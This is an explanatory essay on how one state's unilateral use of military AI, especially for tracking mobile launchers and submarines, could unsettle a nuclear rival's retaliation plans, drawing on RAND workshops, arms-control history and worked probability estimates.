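# How one-sided adoption of military AI can unsettle a nuclear rival's plans

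## What do nuclear powers' plans assume about each other?

Each of the nine nuclear-armed states bases its war plans on beliefs about which of its missiles and submarines a rival could find, how many of them the rival could destroy, and how quickly the rival's leaders would act. Artificial intelligence (AI) in the rival's armed forces can make those beliefs false or leave planners unsure of them. Much then depends on mutual adjustment, in which rivals change their forces, plans or communications in response to each other's new systems, either by agreement or by observation. In one-sided integration, one state fields military AI without any such adjustment with its rival.

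Nuclear powers' assumptions about each other are much older than military AI. Most of them developed between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, as did the vocabulary for discussing them.

### Deterrence and the second strike

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the American research institute RAND, defines deterrence as discouraging an attack on oneself or an ally by threatening to retaliate. A state that loses all its nuclear weapons at the start of a war cannot retaliate with them, so a rival that expects to destroy them all has much less to fear. An attack meant to do this is called a disarming strike. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability.

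A nuclear power can protect its missiles from attack in several ways. It can keep them in hardened silos, which a rival can see but must hit very accurately. It can also put them on submarines or on mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles. Both survive by moving and hiding, so their safety depends more on the rival not knowing where they are than on armour. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts mobile launchers and missile submarines as the most survivable parts of a nuclear force.

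When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, an all-out attack by either would destroy both, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that this condition depends on each side recognising that both can retaliate, as well as on the weapons themselves. In their account, the threat eventually led Washington and Moscow to reduce the role of pre-emptive attack in their war plans. Geist and Lohn write that both superpowers hoped to escape mutual assured destruction, the Americans through missile defence under Ronald Reagan and the Soviets through an elaborate civil defence programme.

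### Kinds of stability, and how they conflict

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or enter an arms race. One of these incentives can exist without the others, and Geist and Lohn separate them by time scale.

First-strike stability exists when no state could launch a surprise attack outside a crisis without serious fear of a devastating reply. Crisis stability concerns the hours and days of a confrontation. Even if neither government wants a nuclear war, one may come to believe that the other is about to strike and that going first would save some of its own forces. Waiting then looks worse to it than attacking. The other government can follow this reasoning too, and has its own reasons to hurry. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this spiral in 1960. Arms-race stability concerns a period of years, and exists when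 neither side sees a need to enlarge or redesign its arsenal for fear of what the other is building.

American and Soviet experts of the Cold War generally treated crisis stability as if it were first-strike stability, according to a paper from the University of Maryland. This simplification is misleading, although it is understandable because missiles and silos are easier to measure than leaders' fear.

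Automatic retaliation can improve first-strike stability but make a crisis more dangerous. If a machine launches a state's missiles whenever it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and loses contact with the leadership, a rival can no longer hope to escape punishment by killing the leaders in the first minutes. A surprise attack therefore becomes less attractive. In a crisis, however, a broken communications link and a faulty sensor could together set the machine off, and nobody would be in a position to notice the mistake or call a halt while talks went on.

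The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how it worked by most accounts, though experts disagree about the details and about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and check for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order to strike the United States. The American counterpart, the Emergency Action Message system, automated the delivery of the launch order to commanders in the field, but only after a human activated it. Neither system used machine learning.

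Governments also want things other than stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, points out that Schelling recommended both nuclear stability and nuclear coercion, and that the United States pursued both, though the two goals are in tension. A planner in Moscow or Beijing therefore cannot assume that an American capability is meant to preserve stability.

### What a plan takes for granted

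A nuclear power's plans depend on estimates of its rival, including how many of its weapons the rival could find and destroy. Suppose a hypothetical state has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one warhead, and its leaders think 20 surviving warheads would be enough to deter anyone. Its planners estimate that the rival could locate 40 launchers at any given moment and destroy nine in ten of those. The state would lose 36 launchers and keep 64, well above the 20 it needs. If the planners come to think the rival could locate 90 and still destroy nine in ten, they would expect to lose 81 and keep only 19, so the plan would no longer work even though the state's own force hasn't changed.

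Planners also need estimates that are harder to quantify, such as how fast the rival makes decisions. A government that plans to pause after a limited strike and offer terms is assuming that its opponent will notice the pause before responding. It also needs to know which signals the rival will understand, and the Cold War record on this is discouraging. Geist and Lohn quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who reckoned that it took five per cent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians and ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge stockpile largely to convince its allies, but Soviet leaders suspected that it was meant for a first strike.

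### Riding out an attack or launching on warning

Which estimates matter most to a state depends on how it plans to retaliate. A state with a ride-out posture plans to absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. Under launch on warning, a state plans to fire when its sensors report an incoming attack, before the attack lands. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes less. In that time, the state must detect and confirm the attack, brief its leader, reach a decision and transmit the order. Shanahan notes that launch on warning can compress the whole process to minutes, whereas leaders in other scenarios may have days or weeks.

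Either posture needs working nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn leaders of attack and carry their orders. American doctrine distinguishes these systems from the authority that the president exercises through them. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

| Estimate | Ride-out posture | Launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival can find and hit | Decisive, since enough weapons have to survive the attack | Less important, since the missiles leave before the attack lands |
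| Time between detection and impact | Of little importance | Decisive |
| Reliability of the warning sensors | Less important, since leaders can wait for actual explosions | Decisive, since a false alarm could start a war |
| Ability to pass on orders | Needed after the attack, over damaged networks | Needed within minutes, over intact networks |

A state that plans to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating assumes that its rival cannot find and destroy too many of its weapons first. Launching on warning relies instead on the state's own sensors and on a few officials staying calm, and it has come close to failing, most famously during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A state can prepare for both. Soviet planning in the 1960s relied on pre-emption alone, but from the early 1970s the Soviet Union developed options for launching on warning and for delayed retaliation.

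### How rivals have adjusted to each other

Nuclear powers have made many of their adjustments to each other without communicating. One side sees what the other has built or where it has moved its forces, and changes its own arrangements. In August 1978, for example, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, which put nearby bomber bases at greater risk. The United States raised the alert level at five bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. Over decades, nuclear powers have responded to each other in the same way by adopting missile submarines and mobile launchers.

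Open adjustment between Washington and Moscow began in earnest after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. In 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct link for emergencies. It let each leader ask what the other was doing before acting on a guess, but it did not limit any weapons.

By the time the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1969, most of those involved thought stability depended on each side being able to retaliate overwhelmingly after a large attack, though some on each side disagreed, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 followed from that view. It restricted each country to a token defence against long-range missiles. A larger defence would do little against a full attack by thousands of warheads, but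 it might well stop the few missiles a country had left after a disarming strike. By giving up such defences, each side protected the other's ability to retaliate. An interim agreement signed alongside the treaty capped strategic delivery systems at their existing levels (The Moscow Times, 2026). In the same year, the two navies adopted rules for close encounters in the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

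The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Soviet Union had declared that such a withdrawal would justify leaving the START treaty on offensive weapons, but Russia stayed in START and negotiated a further agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

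The treaty's reporting rules were perhaps as useful to planners as its limits, because they replaced some of the guesswork in each side's estimates with figures it could check. Each missile carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory, and each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

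That system began to break down before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. American intelligence could still track Russian forces fairly well with its own sensors, but less precisely. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that the State Department judged that Russia had "likely exceeded" the limits at the end of 2025, but had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above them. Russia had offered to keep to the central limits informally for another year after the treaty expired, and Washington never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang,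 2026).

For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, the world's two largest. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. The Federation considers a maximum build-up highly unlikely, but some steps would be quick. The United States, for example, could put nuclear weapons on its bombers within days or weeks. The Federation expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that there are no inspections or data exchanges.

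Few channels of communication remain. The hotline still exists, and Space War reported that Russia notified the United States before testing its Sarmat heavy missile in May 2026, so the practice of announcing launches has continued since the treaty ended. Russia and China also have a launch notification agreement, which the Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* proposes extending to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

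China has never accepted limits on its arsenal. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that it has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping proposed a three-way mechanism for communicating in a crisis. The joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five powers have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

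### The military uses of AI that matter here

New START limited warheads, missiles and launchers, but not the sensors and software a rival might use to look for them. Much of the military interest in AI concerns such sensors and software.

Horowitz and colleagues point out that nuclear forces have used automation for decades, through rule-based programs that follow if-then instructions written by people. Machine-learning systems instead derive their behaviour from patterns in data. They can handle data too plentiful or messy for hand-written rules, but they can also fail in ways their designers did not foresee.

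Military AI affects a second strike most directly through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the sensors and analysis used to find and follow targets. Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can examine, so software that picks out a missile vehicle among thousands of lorries would help a rival find vehicles it would otherwise miss. Early warning needs similar pattern recognition for defence, because the software has to quickly tell a real launch from a fault or a natural event.

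Decision-support systems analyse a situation or recommend actions to a human who decides. They affect how fast a government acts and how it understands events. They also introduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Autonomous vehicles could shadow submarines for long periods or carry weapons, including nuclear ones. AI can also help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and their cyber operations could reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that leaders who doubt the integrity of those networks may not act with deliberation in a crisis.

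Few of these systems need a formal connection to nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, worries most about the sensors, intelligence tools and conventional weapons outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) that feed information into it. AI in these systems could shape a leader's view of an unfolding attack without the leader knowing it had played any part.

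## Why might one side's adoption of AI upset the other side's plans?

Suppose the United States adopts a program that sorts satellite images faster. China cannot tell how many of its mobile launchers the program can pick out, so it decides to keep some missiles ready to fire at short notice. Neither government wants a war and the software works as its makers intended, yet a false alarm has become more dangerous for both countries. The reasoning that leads from the program to the alert has five premises:

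1. A nuclear power bases its plans on estimates of what its rival can find, hit and decide, and how fast.
2. AI changes what the rival can do, or what it may be able to do.
3. Outsiders find it hard to observe how large the change is.
4. Planners who cannot measure a threat prepare for the worse case.
5. The plan they then adopt is riskier for both sides than the old one.

All five premises are empirical, but some have much better support than others. Few people would dispute that plans rest on estimates. The argument requires either that AI can find hidden missiles, which is a technical question, or that a rival believes it can, which is a question about people. The claim about preparing for the worse case mixes advice with prediction, since planners may think they should prepare for it and still fail to. The last premise is the most open to doubt, because a frightened state could also respond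 harmlessly.

Plans also rest on an estimate of how fast science moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that governments made their current plans having experienced only historical rates of progress. As an illustration, not a forecast, they suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

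### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist and Lohn (2018) is the main early statement of the argument. It draws on three workshops RAND held in May and June 2017, where specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040.

Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, attended the first workshop, in Santa Monica. They looked for uses of AI that might interest the nuclear powers in each of four imagined futures, including one in which New START collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic arms. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable, but they also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

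The 19 participants at the second workshop, in San Francisco, disagreed about whether AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, expected the rival to be able to fool the software.

The third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. When the organisers asked how to defeat a rival's AI tracking system, participants suggested attacking its sensors and communications network rather than the AI itself. In a crisis, such an attack could look like the start of a war.

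Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard at their workshops into three camps. The Complacents doubted that AI would change much beyond efficiency and transparency. They thought it would lack data and would still be unable to tell real launchers from decoys in 2040. They also thought that judging whether a rival is escalating was so broad a problem that any machine better at it than people would already outperform people in general. That last reason has weakened since 2017. Pruet and colleagues report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. The shortage of data is harder to fix with better software, because there has never been a nuclear exchange and rivals hide what they can. Geist and Lohn suspected that their workshops under-represented this camp, because the AI engineers who came were unusually interested in safety.

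The Alarmists expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance. Some had seen first-hand earlier attempts to write algorithms for related tasks, and the poor results had made them uneasy. They argued that a system for tracking launchers only has to look highly effective to be destabilising. A state that fears losing its second-strike capability may attack first or enlarge its arsenal.

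The Subversionists focused on how an adversary can interfere with an AI system by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. Such interference could help stability if a state becomes confident that it can hide its launchers from the software, because it can then trust its second strike again. It could also harm stability, since a state that believes it can blind its rival's warning software may decide that a surprise attack would succeed.

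The views of a few dozen people convened by an American institute are weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese planners would behave. The participants agreed that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability but disagreed about how and why, even within the same profession. The Complacents could be right about the technology and the argument could still hold, as long as planners in Moscow and Beijing did not share their view.

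### Why doubt may be enough

Geist and Lohn write that a nearly effective capability might be even more dangerous than one that already works. They say that a system of middling quality feeds uncertainty, but they do not explain why this would make it more dangerous than a working one. One possible reason is that a state facing a perfect tracking system has already lost its deterrent and may simply give way, whereas a state facing an imperfect one still has missiles it can save by acting quickly. But the owner of a perfect system would be more tempted to attack, so the comparison is conjecture. The weaker claim, that a system can cause trouble without working well, has a precedent in missile defence, which Geist and Lohn cite as a technology that fuelled arms racing even though it was not viable.

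Military AI can alarm a state even when it is intended for use against another. According to Geist and Lohn, the United States wanted to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, but Russia and China feared that the same technology would eventually threaten their own. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes an August 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that expresses this fear. In the report, Chen and Zhu argue that AI can threaten a state by making its retaliation less credible, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. Saalman notes that Chinese analyses of this kind draw on Western writing, so the report is weak as independent confirmation of the threat but better as evidence that Chinese academics worry about it.

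Experts disagree about how vulnerable retaliatory forces will become. Stefanick (2025) expects measures that protect missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change the odds of a disarming strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts Geist's suggestion that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". But Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

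### What planners cannot see

Rivals would notice if a state built and laid enough sensors to fill an ocean, but they might not know if it made a breakthrough in the software that analyses data it already collects. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this comparison in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Pruet and colleagues likewise think that advances made inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside.

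Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that, given such gaps, security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" about a rival's capabilities and intentions. He believed the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States, but called the question in a sense irrelevant, since American forces had to be ready either way. He had been blunter in private. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), quotes him advising President Kennedy in 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". By 1967 McNamara thought that even "realistically potential actions" by one side would set off a reaction on the other.

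The American record only partly fits the idea that governments assume the worst about a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) compared 51 official American forecasts of Soviet deployments with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy. Actual deployments exceeded the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. Officials who always assumed the worst would not have guessed too low so often. But a government can still buy more weapons than its forecasts call for, as McNamara's advice to Kennedy implies, so the figures are stronger evidence against worst-case forecasting than against worst-case preparation.

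Other critics reject the idea that rivals' arms programmes follow a pattern of action and reaction. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) calls the American version of it "generally bogus". But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to alarm at Soviet modernisation. Planners do sometimes react strongly to a threat they have misjudged, but they can't be relied on to do so.

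Geist and Lohn's main example of a shift to a riskier plan is Russia. Around 2000, Moscow expected to keep its forces safe by relying on mobile missiles and scrapping its large silo-based ones. It seems to have changed course because it feared American threats to the mobile missiles. It invested in the Sarmat, a heavy missile whose silo would be unlikely to survive an attack on its own, and moved towards launching during an attack instead of waiting until it was over. Russia also worried about American missile defences, so the example does not isolate the effect of AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that nuclear powers in general, if they fear for their forces, will move towards hair-trigger alert, in which missiles are ready to launch almost at once, and will take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. They base this on reasoning, not on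 observed cases.

### When better intelligence would calm both sides

More accurate intelligence could also make war less likely. If states were less able to prepare attacks in secret, their threats would be less plausible and their rivals less afraid. The United States could then assure its allies more easily and manage with a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its adversaries. Geist and Lohn describe this virtuous circle but say it would require all sides to have equivalent access to intelligence and analysis, because a weaker state would otherwise probably consider itself unacceptably vulnerable. Rivals' intentions would also have to be benign, and officials' confidence in their systems would have to be justified.

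Equal access to AI would not be enough to reassure both sides. If two states could each find all of the other's launchers, each would have a reason to fire first. Each side is reassured when it can see that the other is not preparing to attack, but the sensors that show this may be the same ones that locate targets.

### Two other arguments about AI and nuclear war

Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, contrast the film cliché of computers starting nuclear wars with AI that makes war more likely without controlling a weapon. Delegating launch decisions to AI is a real concern too, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses how an AI race might encourage it. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Saalman notes that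 a Chinese white paper a year later referred only to "relevant weapons systems". Even if every government kept such a promise, the problem of one-sided integration would remain, because the promise covers who decides to fire and not what a rival's analysts can find.

A state's own AI could also mislead its leaders if they trusted a decision-support system that had misread a crisis. Researchers have begun to test how AI models reason in such situations, as in the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In the tracking case, by contrast, it is the rival that may overrate the system. More reliable software would make leaders less likely to be misled by their own AI, but it could make the rival more afraid.

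These dangers can still make one another worse. A state that expects an attack on its command network might delegate launch authority to lower levels. Winter-Levy lists this among the responses that protect a second strike but make accidents more likely.

### What would count against the argument

If AI adoption is hard to observe, a rival may never notice it. Russia would then keep its old plan and not respond dangerously. But the United States might come to believe that it had a temporary chance to strike, while Russia kept trusting forces that were no longer safe. The argument applies best when a rival knows enough to be suspicious but too little to measure the threat.

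A rival may also notice the change and not care. The hypothetical state with 100 launchers had a problem when it expected to keep only 19 warheads because its leaders wanted 20. If they had thought five were enough, they could have kept their plan. According to Winter-Levy, many academics think even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, so losing the rest would matter little for deterrence. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage by threatening an adversary's nuclear forces, which gives Moscow and Beijing some reason to care how many of their weapons would survive.

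A worried state can also respond in safer ways. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, mentions decoy launchers and netting over roads, neither of which requires advanced AI. CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* describes how the Soviet navy planned to guard its missile submarines in "bastions" close to home. A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article lists Western success in hunting submarines as one likely reason for this change in deployment. But the Soviet Union was developing options to launch its missiles on warning of an attack in the same period, so a safer response in one part of a nuclear force does not rule out a riskier one elsewhere.

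The choice may depend on how much time a state thinks it has. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to act pre-emptively if it believes it can prepare a response in time. A new class of quieter submarines takes many years to build, whereas a government can order its existing missiles onto higher alert in a day.

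## Can a tracking system that often fails still threaten a rival's ability to retaliate?

In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where a surprise strike would hit them while they are stationary. Pimpale concludes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that tracking matters mainly once a crisis has begun and the launchers have moved out onto roads and into shelters. An attacker then has to detect each vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, send its position to the people who fire the weapon, wait while the weapon flies, and destroy the launcher wherever it has moved. AI can greatly speed up some of these steps but can't speed up others at all.

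### The steps of a strike

Detection depends on having a sensor overhead. Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that they have both for about 30 per cent of hours over land. Using hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they calculate that satellites could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but used to be prohibitively expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth of the ground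 that a satellite of the 2007 design would have covered, so continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands. Cheaper electronics and rockets have done more than AI to bring that within reach.

AI helps most with identification. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing could help train software to recognise them. But launchers are rare, so even a low error rate can produce many false targets. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 200,000 lorries of similar size. A program that spots 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags one lorry in 100 would list 95 real targets and 2,000 false ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only one lorry in 2,000, about half the targets on its list would be lorries.

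Sensors that follow a launcher from the moment it leaves its garrison don't have to pick it out of traffic later unless they lose it. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet has 21 optical satellites, which together pass over a given place six times a day on average, and that it plans to raise this to as many as 30 passes a day. Thirty evenly spaced passes would be 48 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour to get 32 kilometres away. Software can match a vehicle in one image with the same vehicle in the next, and can combine radar, optical and radio sightings, but it can only predict where the vehicle goes between sightings. American planners in the Cold War did something similar by hand when they studied patterns in Soviet missile movements.

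Next, the attacker has to turn a sighting into an order to strike. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s that was to use the AI of the time to translate reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. Today's software could do this much faster, although someone would still have to approve the strike.

AI does little to shorten a missile's flight. Fetter and Sankaran put flight times at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles, depending on range and trajectory, and at hours for cruise missiles aimed at nuclear targets inside Russia or China. In principle, the attacker could send the missile a corrected target position during the flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive one, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the link or even divert the warhead.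 A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, and today's warheads can't manoeuvre after that.

To destroy a launcher, the attacker must succeed at all six steps. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher about 89 per cent of the time. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, that drops to 53 per cent. Perfect identification would raise it only to 59 per cent if the other five steps stayed at 90 per cent.

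### Why the distance of the weapons matters

Because the launcher can move while a weapon is in flight, an attacker has to cover every place it could have reached. Geist and Lohn report results from a RAND model of this problem that accounted for limits on sensing, image processing, weapon speed and kill radius. With ballistic missiles that take ten minutes to arrive, destroying one launcher would require three W88 warheads (each equivalent to 475,000 tonnes of TNT) or five smaller W76 warheads (100,000 tonnes each). One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. Even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from a few minutes' flight away.

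The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher rises steeply with the time since it was last seen. If the launcher can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle whose area grows with the square of that time. If the missile's flight takes thirty minutes instead of ten, the circle is nine times as large, and the number of W88s needed rises from three to about 27. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, the stretch to be covered only triples, and nine warheads might be enough. This rough scaling agrees with Fetter and Sankaran, who estimate several warheads and up to a dozen for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use other roads or drive off-road. Against 100 launchers, three warheads each would mean 300, while 27 each would mean 2,700, far more than the 1,550 that New START allowed either country to deploy.

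By the same arithmetic, an attacker gains most from AI when its weapons are already near the launchers. Suppose that analysing an image and passing on the position takes 20 minutes, and AI cuts this to two. If the missile then flies for 30 minutes, the total delay drops from 50 minutes to 32, and the area the attacker must cover shrinks to about two-fifths of its original size. If the missile flies for only ten minutes, the delay drops from 30 minutes to 12, and the area shrinks to about a sixth.

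A rival can often see where the weapons are, even though it may not see their software. Geist and Lohn expect that a state worried about a disarming strike would be extremely alarmed if such weapons appeared around its borders. The attacker would also be under pressure, because its chance to strike might last only minutes.

### One hundred launchers and twenty survivors

The hypothetical state from earlier has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and its leaders think they need 20 survivors to deter an attack. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker completes all six steps against any one launcher, and assume for now that the outcome for one launcher doesn't affect the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

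| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least 20 survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | Almost certain | Practically zero |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.54 | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 5 | Practically zero | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 1 | Practically zero | 0.37 |

When *p* is 0.9, the defender's plan fails because it needs 20 surviving launchers and can expect only ten. Yet an attacker trying to destroy every launcher would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, or once in 170 if *p* were 0.95. The defender's plan is more likely to fail than work once *p* rises above about 0.8, but the attacker doesn't have an even chance of destroying every launcher until *p* reaches 0.993. Between those two values, the system can ruin the defender's plan even though the attacker can't rely on it to destroy every launcher.

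The gap narrows if the attacker will settle for less. An attacker prepared to absorb five warheads would succeed 6 per cent of the time at 0.9 and 62 per cent of the time at 0.95. Missile defences narrow it further. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting, and considers them grossly inadequate for stopping a nuclear power's retaliation. They plainly are against a full arsenal, but if ten single-warhead missiles survived and the defence fired four interceptors at each, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping them all. If 20 survived and it could fire only two at each, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. These figures favour the defence by assuming that interceptors fail independently and that the missiles carry no decoys. They also leave out submarines and bombers. Still, they suggest why a state might care whether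 ten or 20 of its missiles survive.

So far the defender has known *p*. In practice it would have to guess, because much of the change would be in software it cannot inspect. Suppose its planners think there is a one-in-five chance that *p* is 0.9 and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.3. Their plan almost always works if *p* is 0.3 and almost always fails if *p* is 0.9, so they must expect about a one-in-five chance that it will fail if an attack comes.

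The defender's plan for retaliation would fail one time in five, but averaging its two estimates would hide this. The mean, weighted by how likely the defender thinks each estimate is, is 0.42, which would leave 58 survivors and suggest that nothing is wrong. If the attacker shares the defender's doubts, it sees a chance of complete success of roughly one in 190,000. It would never dare to use the system for a disarming strike, yet the system still creates that risk for the defender. Whether a government would accept the risk depends on how likely it thinks an attack is, and a government that would not accept it may change when it plans to launch.

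### When errors are shared

The chance of one in 38,000 depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker's failures are independent. They wouldn't be, because the same satellites would look for all the launchers and the same program would sort the images, so a mistake about one launcher would often be repeated for many others.

At the extreme, the system works against either all 100 launchers or none. If it works nine times out of ten, *p* is still 0.9 and the average number of survivors is still ten. But the attacker now destroys the whole force in those nine cases, and all 100 launchers survive in the other.

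In a less extreme and more realistic case, the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 0.98 on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, something goes wrong everywhere and the probability drops to 0.18. The average is still 0.9, but about two launchers survive on a good day and about 82 on the bad day. Across all days, the chance of destroying every launcher is about 12 per cent, more than four thousand times what it was when errors were independent. Shared errors thus make a disarming strike far more likely either to succeed completely or to end in catastrophe for the attacker.

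An attacker would badly want to know in advance whether its tracking system was going to work on a given day, but it might not be able to learn this from its own software. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, and it did well under those conditions. When the Air Force tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence readings indicated 90 per cent. A change of viewing angle affects every target at once, so an error like this would make a system that usually works fail against many targets on the same day.

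The defender can have shared weaknesses too. If all its launchers carry the same radio and the rival learns to pick out that radio's signal, the defender may lose its whole force because of that one discovery. Neither side can estimate these risks well by studying one launcher at a time.

### Finding submarines

Hunting submarines involves the same steps, but detection is much harder. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so searchers have to rely on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Winter-Levy explains that the ocean distorts this sound as it travels, shipping adds more background noise every year, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

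Some analysts hope to avoid the problem by using radar satellites to look for the waves that a submarine raises on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical. A shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect if it concentrated its beam on a small area, but its operators would need to know where to point it. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, and missile submarines have good reason to stay deep and move slowly.

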